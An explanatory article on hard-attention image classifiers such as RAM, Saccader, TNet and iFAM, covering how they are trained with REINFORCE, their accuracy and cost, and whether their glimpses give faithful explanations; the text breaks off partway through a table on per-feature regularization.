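# Hard visual attention in image classifiers: interpretability and computational cost

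## How a classifier that looks at glimpses works

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "husky" or "flute". Most classifiers run the same computation over every pixel. A classifier with hard visual attention instead picks a few small regions of the picture, called glimpses, and processes only those. An extra part of the neural network picks the glimpses, and it learns to do this from the same labelled examples that train the network to classify.

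Since 2014, researchers have hoped that hard attention would make image classifiers easier to interpret and reduce the computation they need. If a network worked from four small patches, showing a person those patches should reveal what the decision was based on. A network that skips most of an image should also need less arithmetic. Critics reply that the choice of patches is itself opaque, that information about the rest of the image can reach the classifier without passing through the glimpses, and that the most interpretable designs use more computation than they save. Most of these disputes depend on details of how the networks work.

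### Every pixel, weighted regions, or a few regions

The ordinary image classifier of the past decade is a convolutional network. It slides small learned filters over the whole image and passes the results through further layers of filters until the last layer produces the label. The computation it needs grows with the number of pixels. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025) report in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* that, with the same model, a 224 by 224 pixel web image takes 64 times the computation of a 28 by 28 pixel handwritten digit, and a 900 by 1600 pixel street scene takes more than 1,800 times as much as the digit.

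Each internal feature of such a network has a receptive field, the area of the input image that can influence it. A feature in the first layer may depend on a square three pixels wide. Each further layer widens the square, and features near the end usually depend on most of the image. A designer can limit the receptive field. In *Saccader* (Elsayed, Kornblith and Le, 2019), each feature depends on 77 by 77 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. Without such a limit, a feature assigned to one location can carry information from far outside it.

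*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard account of attention, using a system that writes captions for photographs. The network computes a feature vector for each location in the image and a positive weight for each vector, with the weights summing to one. Suppose there are two locations, with features a₁ and a₂ and weights 0.9 and 0.1. Soft attention passes on the weighted sum, 0.9a₁ + 0.1a₂. Hard attention treats the weights as probabilities and draws one location, so it passes on a₁ alone with probability 0.9 and a₂ alone with probability 0.1.

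In soft attention, a feature with a small weight, such as 0.1, still enters the blend and can change the prediction, as Elsayed and colleagues point out. A picture of the large weights may therefore leave out something the prediction depended on. Soft attention also saves no computation, because the network has to compute features everywhere before it can weight them. *Learning Wake-Sleep Recurrent Attention Models* (2015) concluded that any computational gain from attention requires hard attention.

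Some hard-attention models, such as the hard version of Xu and colleagues' captioning network, run a convolutional network over the entire image before sampling a location, so they discard features they have already computed. A stricter design crops the image before processing it.

### One image through the Recurrent Attention Model

The Recurrent Attention Model (RAM), which Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, set the pattern for the stricter design. They tested it first on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The example that follows uses one of those images, a 7.

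RAM starts at a random location and crops a square of 8 by 8 pixels around it. The crop covers 64 of the image's 784 pixels, enough to show part of a stroke. One small layer turns the crop into 128 numbers, another turns the coordinates of its centre into 128 more, and a third merges the two sets into a glimpse vector of 256 numbers. The glimpse vector must include the coordinates because a horizontal stroke suggests a 7 at the top of the image but a 2 at the bottom.

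Next, the glimpse vector updates the recurrent state, a list of 256 numbers that serves as the model's memory. The new state depends on the old state and the new glimpse, so it accumulates information from all the crops so far, and training determines what it keeps. A "location network" computes a pair of coordinates from this state, and the model draws the next location at random from a bell curve of fixed width centred on them. It then crops the image there and repeats the process. After the last glimpse, a final layer uses the state to compute a probability for each of the ten digits.

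The selector is the part of the model that chooses where to glimpse, and its rule for choosing is the policy. The predictor is the part that turns the selected regions into a class. In RAM, the location network is the selector, and the encoder, the state and the final layer make up the predictor, but the two are far from separate because both use the same 256 numbers. The ordered list of locations is the scanpath, a term from research on human eye movements. Because RAM draws its locations at random, one image can produce different scanpaths on different runs.

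The scheme worked on the digits. A model limited to one random glimpse misclassified 42.85% of test images. The error fell to 6.27% with a second glimpse, the first that the selector could place, then to 2.7% with three and 1.29% with six. A plain two-layer network that saw the full image had an error of 1.35%. RAM's advantage was larger on cluttered images. When Mnih and colleagues placed a digit at random in a 100 by 100 pixel image and scattered fragments of other digits around it, RAM with eight glimpses had an error of 10.83%, against 16.51% for a convolutional network with about as many parameters. The comparison networks were tiny even for 2014, so these results establish that the mechanism can learn to find a digit, but not much about how well it works on photographs.

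For the cluttered images, RAM used a more elaborate glimpse, made of several square crops around the same centre. Each square was twice as wide as the one before, and all were reduced to 12 by 12 pixels. This imitates the human retina, which is sharp in the middle and coarse at the edges. For the 100 by 100 pixel images, RAM used four squares. The widest was 96 pixels across, so a single glimpse near the centre covered about 92% of the image, with the widest square at an eighth of the full resolution in each direction. "Glimpse" in this literature can therefore mean a small patch alone or a small patch plus a blurred view of nearly all the rest of the image.

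In December 2014, *Multiple Object Recognition with Visual Attention* (Ba, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu, 2014) introduced a successor, DRAM, which added convolutional layers to the glimpse encoder and could read several objects in turn. It also added a network that uses a low-resolution version of the whole image, the coarse view, to place the first glimpse. To keep the classifier from relying on the coarse view instead of the glimpses, DRAM splits its recurrent state into two layers and connects the classifier only to the lower one, which does not receive the coarse view.

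The basic design has changed little since RAM. In *FoAViS*, Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026) compare two dozen models, from RAM to their own, and note that RAM already had the full set of parts: a component to crop a glimpse, another to encode it, a memory, a policy and an output layer. Later models use stronger versions of these parts.

### Why choosing a location needs its own training rule

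To train a neural network, backpropagation calculates how much a small change in each weight would change the error, and each weight is then moved slightly in the direction that lowers the error. This requires every step of the computation from the weight to the error to be smooth, and the step that picks a location is not.

Suppose a small change to one of the selector's weights raises the probability of choosing the left half of the image from 0.50 to 0.51, but the model has already sampled the right half on this run. The crop and the prediction stay the same, so the measured effect of the change is zero. *Describing Multimedia Content using Attention-based Encoder--Decoder Networks* (2015) states that the derivatives through a discrete choice are zero, so backpropagation gives no information on how to choose better. The error on a crop shows how to read that crop better, but not how the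 model would have done with another crop, which it never processed.

A classifier can make the crop change smoothly as it moves, for instance by fading the crop's edges so that a slight shift changes the pixel values only slightly. Hassler and colleagues list several models that do this, but add that such designs have become less common because researchers found random draws easier to optimise in practice.

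RAM handles random draws with REINFORCE, a rule from reinforcement learning that Williams published in 1992. The model makes its choice, finds out whether the final answer was right, and then makes the choice more or less likely in future. For a single glimpse the update is

Δθ = η · (R − b) · ∇ log π(l)

Here θ stands for the selector's weights and η for a small step size. π(l) is the probability that the policy assigned to the location l it drew, and ∇ log π(l) is the direction in which to move the weights to make l more probable. R is the reward, 1 for a correct classification and 0 for a wrong one, and the baseline b is an estimate of the model's average reward. The update makes l more likely to be drawn again if R is above b and less likely if R is below it.

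A case with two locations shows the arithmetic. A digit lies in the left half of an image and the right half is blank. The selector has one weight, θ, and picks the left half with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). It starts at θ = 0, so p = 0.5. Assume the predictor is right whenever the glimpse lands on the left and wrong whenever it lands on the right. For this selector ∇ log π works out as 1 − p for the left half and −p for the right, that is, 0.5 and −0.5. With a step size of 1 the possible updates are these:

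| Location drawn | Reward | Change in θ, no baseline | Change in θ, baseline 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Right | 0 | −0.5 × 0 = 0 | −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25 |

Both columns average 0.25, which is the true gradient of the expected reward. Without the baseline, half of the runs produce an update that is too large and the other half produce no update. With the baseline, a hit and a miss produce the same update, which moves θ to 0.25 and raises the probability of the left half to 0.56.

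The even split is a favourable case for the baseline. If the selector already chose the left with probability 0.8, a baseline of 0.8 would give changes of 0.04 and 0.64. These are more scattered than the 0.2 and 0 produced without a baseline, though the average is again the same. Mnih and colleagues claim only that a baseline may reduce the scatter.

A persistent problem with REINFORCE is that its gradient estimates have high variance. RAM gets one reward at the end of a whole sequence, and that reward multiplies the gradient term for every location in it. If the third of six glimpses landed on blank background and the answer was still right, the update makes that useless glimpse more likely. Over many runs, the updates to a choice that has no effect on the result average out to zero. But the rule also does nothing to remove useless glimpses, because a correct answer earns the same reward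 whether or not every glimpse helped.

In *Near-Optimal Glimpse Sequences for Improved Hard Attention Neural Network Training*, Harvey, Teng and Wood (2019) blame this noise for the difficulty of moving beyond images of digits. When they trained a RAM-type model on photographs of faces, its glimpses after the first spread almost evenly across the image, which suggests the selector had learned almost nothing. Mnih and colleagues had also found it hard to learn a policy over more than 25 locations when they used a fixed grid instead of free coordinates.

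RAM therefore uses REINFORCE to train only the location network, while ordinary backpropagation trains the rest of the model to give the right label from whatever crops the location network selects. Later researchers have also changed the reward. Hassler and colleagues reward each glimpse separately, by how much it reduces classification error, and their policy chooses among 4,096 grid positions. Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026) still use the original method, training *EVA*, a model built on RAM's modules, with a reward of 0 or 1 and a baseline.

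### Two ways to count the cost

Papers on hard attention usually report computation in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations needed to process one image. Modern networks need billions. This theoretical count does not depend on the machine. Some authors count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the figure, so counts from different papers may not be comparable. Latency is the measured time to process one image on given hardware.

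Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) warn in *The Efficiency Misnomer* that a model with few FLOPs may still be slow, because the count ignores how much work can run in parallel and how long the processor spends fetching data from memory. Hard attention can be slow for the first reason. A graphics processor can apply a convolutional filter to thousands of locations at once, but the recurrent attention model (RAM) cannot crop its second glimpse until it has processed the first, which determines where the second will be. It must therefore process six glimpses one after another, however little arithmetic each one takes.

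A third measure is throughput, the number of images processed per second. A system that handles a batch of 100 images in one second has a throughput of 100 images per second and a latency of one second. Batching partly makes up for the time lost by working in sequence, since the processor can take the first glimpse of every image together. It doesn't help a robot or a car that needs to classify a single image.

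### Faithful and plausible explanations

Assessing the claim about interpretability requires distinguishing faithful explanations from plausible ones, as researchers on language models have done most carefully. A faithful explanation correctly states what the model's output depended on, while a plausible one looks right to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and a convincing but false explanation of that prediction leaves the judge worse off than no explanation would.

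Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot certify that an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who knew what the model was doing would not need the explanation. People's approval measures plausibility instead. Faithfulness also comes in degrees, so an explanation can be accurate enough for one task or kind of input but not for another. Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that a designer's claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" still needs proof. Their example is attention in language models, which researchers had assumed was inherently interpretable until others tested it.

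The usual way to explain an ordinary image classifier's output is a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by its estimated influence on that output. A separate procedure computes the map after the network has been trained, and around 2018 several groups found reasons to distrust these maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, erasing what it had learned. The maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that uses no trained model. The maps from two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, did change.

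*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tested interpretability methods by erasing the pixels each method ranked highest, retraining the network on the damaged images, and measuring how far accuracy fell. Three common methods, plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, did no better than choosing pixels at random, though two methods that combine many noisy maps did much better. With 90% of the pixels erased at random, a retrained network still classified 63.53% of images correctly, compared with 76.68% on intact images. Photographs are so redundant that good accuracy from a small part of an image is weak evidence that the part was especially informative.

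The case against heatmaps has weakened somewhat. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the randomisation test depend on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes when the images contain several objects and only one determines the label. But Rudin's objections in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) would apply even to better heatmaps. She argued that an explanation computed afterwards can never match the model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. She also argued that a heatmap shows where a network is looking but not what it does with that part of the image. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on one photograph of a dog are practically the same. She proposed building models that are interpretable from the start.

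Advocates of hard attention adopted that remedy. Elsayed and colleagues cite Adebayo, Hooker and Rudin in their opening paragraph, then propose a classifier that uses only selected patches. Pan and colleagues start from the same complaint about heatmaps seven years later. But Rudin's point about the husky and the flute also applies to glimpses, since a crop of the dog's face, like a heatmap, shows only where the evidence came from.

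## The view that hard attention is interpretable by design

Elsayed and colleagues made a full case for this view in 2019, when they introduced Saccader. Hard-attention models, they wrote, have a controller that selects the parts of the image that contribute to the decision, "which provides interpretability by design". Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The predictor computes the class from the pixels inside the selected patches and from nothing else.
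2. Pixels that the predictor never received cannot be part of its evidence.
3. Anyone who runs the model can display the selected patches.

It follows that the displayed patches contain all of the predictor's evidence.

A heatmap must be tested to establish that it is faithful. With hard attention, a limited kind of faithfulness follows from how the network's parts connect, so it holds for every image. But this only establishes that the predictor's evidence lies within the selected patches, not which pixels in a patch mattered or why they counted towards one class rather than another. It also doesn't cover the selector. Elsayed and colleagues concede that the selector has access to the whole image and that its choices remain difficult to interpret.

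### Why a small weight is not enough

Elsayed and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace (2019) as evidence that soft-attention weights can mislead. Jain and Wallace studied text classifiers that use soft attention. They compared the attention weights with other measures of each word's importance, then searched for different weights that would barely change the prediction. According to the summary in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), the weights often did not correlate with the other measures, and a completely different set of weights often produced the same prediction.

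Wiegreffe and Pinter objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the search had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and treated each weight as independent. But when they trained models to use different weights, they also found alternatives, which suggests that attention is not always a faithful explanation.

None of these experiments directly shows a low-weighted word deciding an outcome. *The elephant in the interpretability room* also describes a training method from 2020 that comes closer. It lowers the attention weights on a chosen set of words while the model demonstrably still relies on them, so a display of those weights would hide words that the model used.

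The text classifiers in this debate had another weakness. They processed each sentence in both directions before weighting the words, so the vector for one word already carried information about the others. Selecting a single vector, as hard attention does, would not remove that information. Image classifiers share this weakness, so the argument that hard attention is interpretable by design works only if each vector also has a small receptive field.

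### How Saccader limits what the predictor receives

Saccader's predictor is an adapted BagNet, the network that Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. ImageNet is a standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. BagNet computes class scores for each small patch of an image and averages them across patches to score the whole image. To keep the receptive field small, it replaces many of the usual three-position-wide filters with filters one position wide, which only combine features at a single location.

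Brendel and Bethge use "interpretability" narrowly, to mean how evidence from small patches combines into a decision about the image. BagNet's final score is just the average of its patch scores, so each patch contributes its own score divided by the number of patches. They collected the highest-scoring patches for each class to see what the network had learned. The network often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. It also labelled a picture of a cleaver "Granny Smith", and the highest-scoring patches showed the apple-like edges of sliced cucumber.

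Saccader uses patches of 77 by 77 pixels, while the largest that Brendel and Bethge tested were 33 by 33. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, the patches are spaced 8 pixels apart, which gives 19 positions in each direction and 361 in all. The network computes 2,048 features for every patch in a single pass over the image. Harvey and colleagues point out that this full pass is why the Saccader paper advertises interpretability and not efficiency. One layer compresses the 2,048 features into 512 "what" features, and another converts those into scores for the 1,000 classes.

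The selector passes the same 2,048 features through four more layers, two of which combine neighbouring locations, to produce 512 "where" features per location. Each of these depends on an area of 141 by 141 pixels. The names "what" and "where" refer to two pathways in the human visual system, one for recognising objects and one for locating them. A further layer mixes the "what" and "where" features into one vector of 512 numbers for each location, written F_ij for row i and column j.

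A component called the Saccader cell then chooses one location at a time. It keeps a map C with a 1 at every location it has already chosen and a 0 everywhere else. Each choice takes three steps:

1. The cell scores every location as (F_ij · a)/√512 − 100,000 C_ij, where a is a learned vector, and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one.
2. It uses those weights to average the vectors F_ij over the whole image, and converts the 512 averages into weights for the 512 features.
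3. It scores every location again, this time as the weighted sum of that location's features minus 100,000 C_ij, and converts the scores into probabilities. These probabilities are the policy.

The penalty of 100,000 makes the probability of returning to the same location practically zero. After training, the cell picks the most probable location instead of sampling one, so the same image always produces the same glimpses, unlike in RAM. The second step averages over the whole image, so any part of the image can affect which patch comes next.

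After the last glimpse, Saccader averages the class scores of the chosen patches. Suppose three glimpses give "husky" scores of 6, 2 and 1, and "wolf" scores of 4, 3 and 3.5. The averages are 3 for "husky" and 3.5 for "wolf", so the model predicts "wolf". A person checking the prediction can see that the first patch scored higher for "husky" but the other two outweighed it. RAM does not allow this check, because its recurrent state combines all the glimpses before the final layer computes any class probabilities.

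This partly answers Rudin's objection about the husky and the flute, since a Saccader patch has a separate score for each class. But it is still as hard as in any other network to tell why the pixels in the patch produce those scores.

### Training in three stages

Six different glimpses from 361 locations can form about two quadrillion sequences. An untrained model would also rarely pick the right class out of 1,000, so REINFORCE would have very few successes to learn from. In an earlier abstract for the paper, Elsayed and colleagues blamed the many possible choices and rare rewards for the failure of training on ImageNet. Their remedy was to get the model to a point where it often earned rewards before using REINFORCE. They used only class labels throughout, with no labels for where the objects were.

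In the first stage, the predictor learns to classify images from all 361 patches together, without the selector. Training raises the average score of the correct class.

The second stage trains the selector while the predictor's weights stay fixed. For each training image, the procedure ranks the 361 patches by their highest score for any class, and the selector learns to visit the top 12 in that order. Elsayed and colleagues call this self-supervised because the targets come from the model's own scores.

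The third stage trains the whole model with six glimpses and introduces REINFORCE. For each image, the model samples two sequences of locations and receives the same all-or-nothing reward as RAM. The REINFORCE baseline is the average accuracy on the current batch of images. Backpropagation continues to improve the class scores for the sampled patches.

The highest-scoring patches tend to cluster around one striking feature, so the second patch often adds little to the first. The last stage can correct this because REINFORCE rewards the whole sequence, and so can favour a lower-ranked patch that shows something new.

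### Accuracy with a few patches

Elsayed and colleagues presented most of their results as curves. *Hard-Attention for Scalable Image Classification* (Papadopoulos, Korus and Memon, 2021) gives the numbers behind some of these curves in a table and uses them as a baseline for a later model. The numbers are top-1 accuracies, the percentage of images for which the highest-scoring class is correct.

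| Glimpses | Saccader | DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.79 | 49.72 |
| 4 | – | 64.26 |
| 6 | 70.31 | – |
| 8 | – | 67.5 |
| 20 | 72.02 | 65.15 |
| 30 | 72.27 | – |

Saccader did better with two glimpses than DRAM did with any number in the table. It also kept improving well past the six glimpses used in its training, while DRAM got worse when it took more glimpses than it was trained with. Saccader has fewer parameters than DRAM (35.6 million versus 45.6 million), so network size does not explain its lead.

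The comparison with Saccader used a restricted version of DRAM, however. The best versions of DRAM classify from crops at several resolutions, the coarsest of which covers nearly the whole image. Elsayed and colleagues considered this a threat to interpretability, so they gave DRAM's classifier only the sharp 77 by 77 pixel crop and the average colour of the two wider crops. Its selector could still use all three crops. The table therefore shows how DRAM performs when its classifier has much less evidence than its designers intended.

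Elsayed and colleagues also tried simpler ways of choosing patches. Random choice gave poor accuracy with few glimpses and improved slowly as the patches covered more of the image. Choosing the patches with the strongest edges also did poorly. A third method took patches in order of their highest class score, which is the order the selector imitates in the second stage of training. With few glimpses, this method was far more accurate than random choice, but it remained less accurate than Saccader. Its accuracy rose slowly with extra glimpses because they clustered around the same few features.

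A test on 3,906 ImageNet photographs suggests roughly how much the restrictions reduce accuracy. ResNet-v2-50, an ordinary convolutional network that processes the whole image, classified 76.7% correctly. Saccader's version of BagNet, which averages all its patches, scored 72.0%, and Saccader itself scored 70.1%. Most of the loss came from confining each feature to a small patch, and less than a third came from discarding patches.

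Elsayed and colleagues got their best result by using a separate, larger network, NASNet, to make the prediction. Saccader chose locations on a 224 by 224 pixel copy of the image, and NASNet received the matching 113 by 113 pixel patches from a sharper copy of 331 by 331 pixels. With six glimpses, this combination reached a top-1 accuracy of 75.03% and a top-5 accuracy of 91.19%. NASNet processed 29.47% of the image on average. The larger network and the sharper image both helped, since the same combination on 224 by 224 pixel images scored between Saccader alone and the best result.

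Six patches of that size would cover about 70% of the image if they lay side by side. They cover only 29.47%, the area of about two and a half patches, because they overlap heavily, so six glimpses often give the reader of the explanation only two or three distinct views. The patches can overlap this much because the Saccader cell rules out only the exact locations it has already chosen, and the neighboring candidate is 8 pixels away.

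These are results from 2019, and even then Elsayed and colleagues acknowledged that Saccader trailed the best ordinary networks.

### The reviewers' objections

Three reviewers assessed Elsayed and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and did not fully agree on accepting it. The meta-reviewer, who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, favoured acceptance, calling the model "not extremely novel" but finding it interesting that anyone could train an accurate hard-attention classifier on ImageNet at all.

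One reviewer asked why the selector needed extra layers of its own. The authors ran the model without them, and accuracy was poor. They explained that the extra layers give the selector a wider receptive field, which helps it choose the next location. They thought this did not affect interpretability, because the classification path still had a receptive field of 77 by 77 pixels. On the by-design view, then, the selector can use any amount of the image as long as the predictor's receptive field stays limited.

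Another reviewer complained that the paper compared Saccader only with other models that choose glimpses, when an easy alternative was an ordinary network with a class activation map. This is a heatmap made by applying the network's final classifier separately at each location of its last feature layer. The authors replied that these maps rely on the assumption that features in the last layer still correspond to the same places in the image. They described their predictor as a network that makes class activation maps with a guaranteed limit on the receptive field. Brendel and Bethge had already drawn this contrast for BagNet.

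The guarantee is real, but the reply also called class activation maps fragile, citing Hooker and colleagues, whose benchmark covered gradient-based heatmaps and not class activation maps. GradCAM, which is closely related to class activation maps, had also passed the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues. The authors did not run the comparison the reviewer wanted, so the paper does not show how often Saccader's patches would differ from the bright areas of an ordinary map.

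The same reviewer objected that the second stage of training, in which the selector learns to visit the patches that the predictor already scores highly, "creates a self-feedback loop". If the predictor has learned to recognise a tench by an angler's fingers, the selector will learn to select them. The authors agreed that the stage introduces a bias but argued that the bias is useful, because accuracy was lower without it. The final policy also differed from the ranking it had imitated and performed better. The reviewer accepted that this answered most of the concern.

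The answer concerns accuracy, but the loop also affects how a person should interpret the glimpses. Although they still show the predictor's evidence, training has steered them towards patches on which the predictor gives some class a high score, and away from patches that might have raised doubts. A convincing set of glimpses is therefore not independent evidence that the classification is right.

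The reviewer's broadest objection was that Saccader does not use the arrangement of features across the image. It scores each patch separately and averages the scores, so the same patches would give the same result wherever they appeared in the image. The reviewer noted that classifying a cancer image requires information about both the border of a lesion and the distribution of dense tissue across the whole image. The authors did not dispute this, but replied that classifying natural photographs is an important problem in its own right and that accuracy on ImageNet predicts accuracy on other collections of natural photographs. The published paper leaves medical images to future work.

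Models that ignore how an object's parts are arranged can still do well on ImageNet, so this weakness is easy to miss. Brendel and Bethge observe that, for a model like BagNet, five unconnected wheels would be stronger evidence of a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of one. Ordinary networks may also make little use of arrangement on ImageNet. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled the images into textures that people found much harder to recognise, the accuracy of VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%.

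Losing large-scale structure matters more for tree bark. In *Toward an Optimal Configuration for Tree Species Classification from Bark Images* (2026), a model scores patches of a trunk separately and combines them with soft attention, so it cannot use the ridges, plates and rows of pores that a human observer uses. Its attention weights were nearly uniform, with no consistent spatial pattern, and larger patches made them more uniform still. Unlike the bark model, Saccader discards patches, but it also scores them separately and so loses the same kind of structure.

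Saccader averages across patches, which makes each patch's contribution easy to read off but discards their spatial arrangement. Changing the model to use that arrangement would weaken the case for it as an interpretable model. RAM feeds the coordinates of every glimpse into its recurrent state, so it could learn that one feature belongs above another, but it has no separate score for each glimpse.

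### The same argument in newer networks

Many recent image classifiers are transformers. A transformer divides the image into small squares, called tokens, and every layer combines information from all the tokens to update each token's features. After a few layers, one token's features can depend on the entire image. *SAP-ViT* (2026), which presents a transformer for medical images, notes that BagNet's approach was not designed for such features. The SAP-ViT model splits each class score into one term per token, much as BagNet does for patches. But because each token's features already include information from other tokens, these terms can be traced to places in the image only approximately.

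*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter solution. The selector in its model, iFAM, processes the whole image and marks each token as in or out. The predictor is a second transformer. Transformers compute a score for each pair of tokens and convert it into a weight with an exponential. iFAM sets the score to minus infinity whenever either token is out, which makes the weight exactly zero. iFAM usually keeps a whole object instead of a few small squares, so its explanations are coarser than Saccader's. Its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is 84.3%.

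Aniraj and colleagues measured how much each part of this design matters, using images of 200 bird species. They trained the models on ordinary photographs, then tested them on similar photographs and on images of birds against misleading backgrounds. A model that relies on the background should do much worse on the second test.

| Version of the model | Accuracy, ordinary backgrounds (%) | Accuracy, misleading backgrounds (%) |
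|---|---|---|
| iFAM, hard mask on the predictor's input | 90.1 | 86.1 |
| Soft mask on the predictor's input | 90.6 | 85.7 |
| No second stage, soft mask on final features | 89.1 | 76.0 |

Masking the final features instead of the input lowered accuracy on misleading backgrounds by about ten points, while softening the mask lowered it by only 0.4. The soft masks in this experiment were already close to all-or-nothing, so the 0.4-point drop probably understates how much ordinary soft attention lets through. The receptive field still seems to matter more than whether the mask is hard or soft. Masks from a network trained on outlines of the birds support the same conclusion, with accuracy on misleading backgrounds at 88.8% when they were applied to the input and 74.8% when they were applied to the final features.

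A user can also act on this kind of explanation. iFAM sorts the selected tokens into parts that keep roughly the same meaning from image to image. In a test with cats and dogs, the training photographs mostly showed cats indoors and dogs outdoors, and one of the eight parts captured indoor furnishings. When Aniraj and colleagues removed that part from the predictor's input, accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 78.8% to 81.7% without retraining. Removing a part from an earlier model that masks its final features raised accuracy only from 75.5% to 76.8%.

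## The view that glimpses explain a prediction and save computation too

Saccader and iFAM both run a network over the whole image before discarding any of it, so they offer explanations but save little or no computation. Other researchers build hard-attention models that process only a thumbnail of the image and a few detailed crops. In their view, skipping most of the image both saves computation and provides an explanation, which is the list of regions the model did process.

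Papadopoulos and colleagues made this case in 2021 with TNet, short for Traversal Network. Earlier researchers had wanted hard attention for one of three reasons: interpretability, less computation, or less high-resolution data to collect. TNet was meant to provide all three. Elsayed and colleagues had already claimed some interpretability by design, and Papadopoulos and colleagues added that it comes "without any extra cost beyond inference", where inference is the ordinary use of a trained model to classify an image.

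### An explanation at no extra cost

A hard-attention model computes its crop locations as part of classifying an image, so displaying them takes no further passes, whereas most heatmaps need more computation after classification. Gradient-based methods such as GradCAM need a backward pass from a class score back towards the image. Other methods cover one patch of the image at a time, classify the image again, and measure how far the score falls, so covering 100 patches takes 100 more forward passes.

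This contrast is fair for the methods that Papadopoulos and colleagues cite, but not for every heatmap. A class activation map needs no backward pass in a network that averages its features before a linear final layer, as many ordinary networks do. BagNet also produces its patch scores in the forward pass. A heatmap can be specific to a class, whereas TNet's list of locations is the same whether a user asks why the answer was "husky" or why it was not "wolf".

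### How TNet moves from a thumbnail to close-ups

Papadopoulos and colleagues explain TNet with an image of 896 by 896 pixels, a size they used for satellite photographs. The model works through it in levels:

1. TNet shrinks the whole image to 224 by 224 pixels, the coarse view. A convolutional network, the feature extractor, turns this into one feature vector and a grid of intermediate features.
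2. A location module uses the intermediate features to score the candidate regions, here the four quarters of the image, and converts the scores into probabilities.
3. TNet samples two regions without replacement. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first draw picks the first region, the other three rise to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the second draw.
4. It crops both regions from the original image, shrinks each from 448 to 224 pixels across, and runs the same feature extractor on them. Each crop shows its region at twice the resolution of the coarse view.
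5. The location module divides each crop into four again and samples one region from each. These last two crops are 224 pixels across in the original, so TNet processes them at full resolution.
6. A positional encoding module adds each region's row, column and scale to its feature vector, using sine and cosine functions. Without this step, the averaging that follows would lose track of where each feature came from.
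7. TNet averages the five vectors (one for the coarse view and four for the crops), and a classification module turns the average into class scores.

RAM has to process its glimpses one after another, but TNet can process all the crops of one level in parallel. This means that TNet cannot use what it finds in one crop to choose another on the same level. It chooses both of its first two crops from the coarse view alone, before processing either, and Papadopoulos and colleagues list this as a limitation. The resulting record is a tree rather than a scanpath, since it shows which larger region led to each close-up but no order within a level.

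For the satellite photographs, TNet used nine overlapping candidate crops per level, each half as wide as the region it came from. With four crops, it covered 37.91% of the image at the middle resolution and less than 12.5% at the finest. For ImageNet, the coarse view was 77 by 77 pixels, and TNet chose crops of the same size from 25 overlapping candidates in a 224 by 224 pixel image.

If TNet's classification module is a single linear layer, as in the paper's example, the scores of the averaged vector equal the average of the scores that each region's vector would get alone. A user could then see how much each region contributed to each class, much as with Saccader. Papadopoulos and colleagues don't present TNet's explanations this way, although doing so would take almost no extra computation.

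The first step of the argument for Saccader fails for TNet, however, because one of the contributions would come from the coarse view. TNet's predictor receives a blurred version of the entire image, so the displayed crops do not contain all of its evidence. Papadopoulos and colleagues accordingly claim only "a degree of interpretability", and they separately tested how well the crops do without the coarse view.

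### Rewarding each glimpse separately

TNet learns from class labels alone. For an image x with correct label y and a sampled set of locations l, training moves the weights in the direction

∇ log p(y | l, x) + λ · (R − b) · ∇ log p(l | x)

The first term makes the correct label more probable given the crops. The second is REINFORCE with RAM's all-or-nothing reward R, and λ sets its weight. The baseline b is a running average of the reward. After each batch of images, it becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the batch's average reward.

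Both terms come from trying to raise the average of log p(y | l, x) over the sets of locations the policy might draw. That average rises if the model makes better use of the crops it gets or draws good crops more often. The exact second term would contain log p(y | l, x), but Papadopoulos and colleagues replace it with R, which is either 0 or 1, to make the updates less noisy.

This rule has the same weakness as RAM's, in that a correct answer reinforces every location in the set, including one that missed the object. To counter this, TNet also classifies the image from each crop's feature vector separately and applies the same rule to each of these predictions. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this per-feature regularization. On ImageNet, the joint prediction gets a weight of 0.3, and the separate predictions share the remaining 0.7.

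Suppose TNet takes three crops of a dog photograph and classifies it correctly. The crops of the head and the back would each have given the right answer alone, but the crop of the lawn would not. With a baseline of 0.7, the multipliers on each location's REINFORCE term are:

| Crop | Right on its own? | Without per-feature regularization | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Yes | 0.3 | 0.09 + 0.07 = 0.16 |
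| Back | Yes | 0.3 | 0.09 + 0.07 = 0.16 |
| Lawn | No | 0.3 | 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07 |

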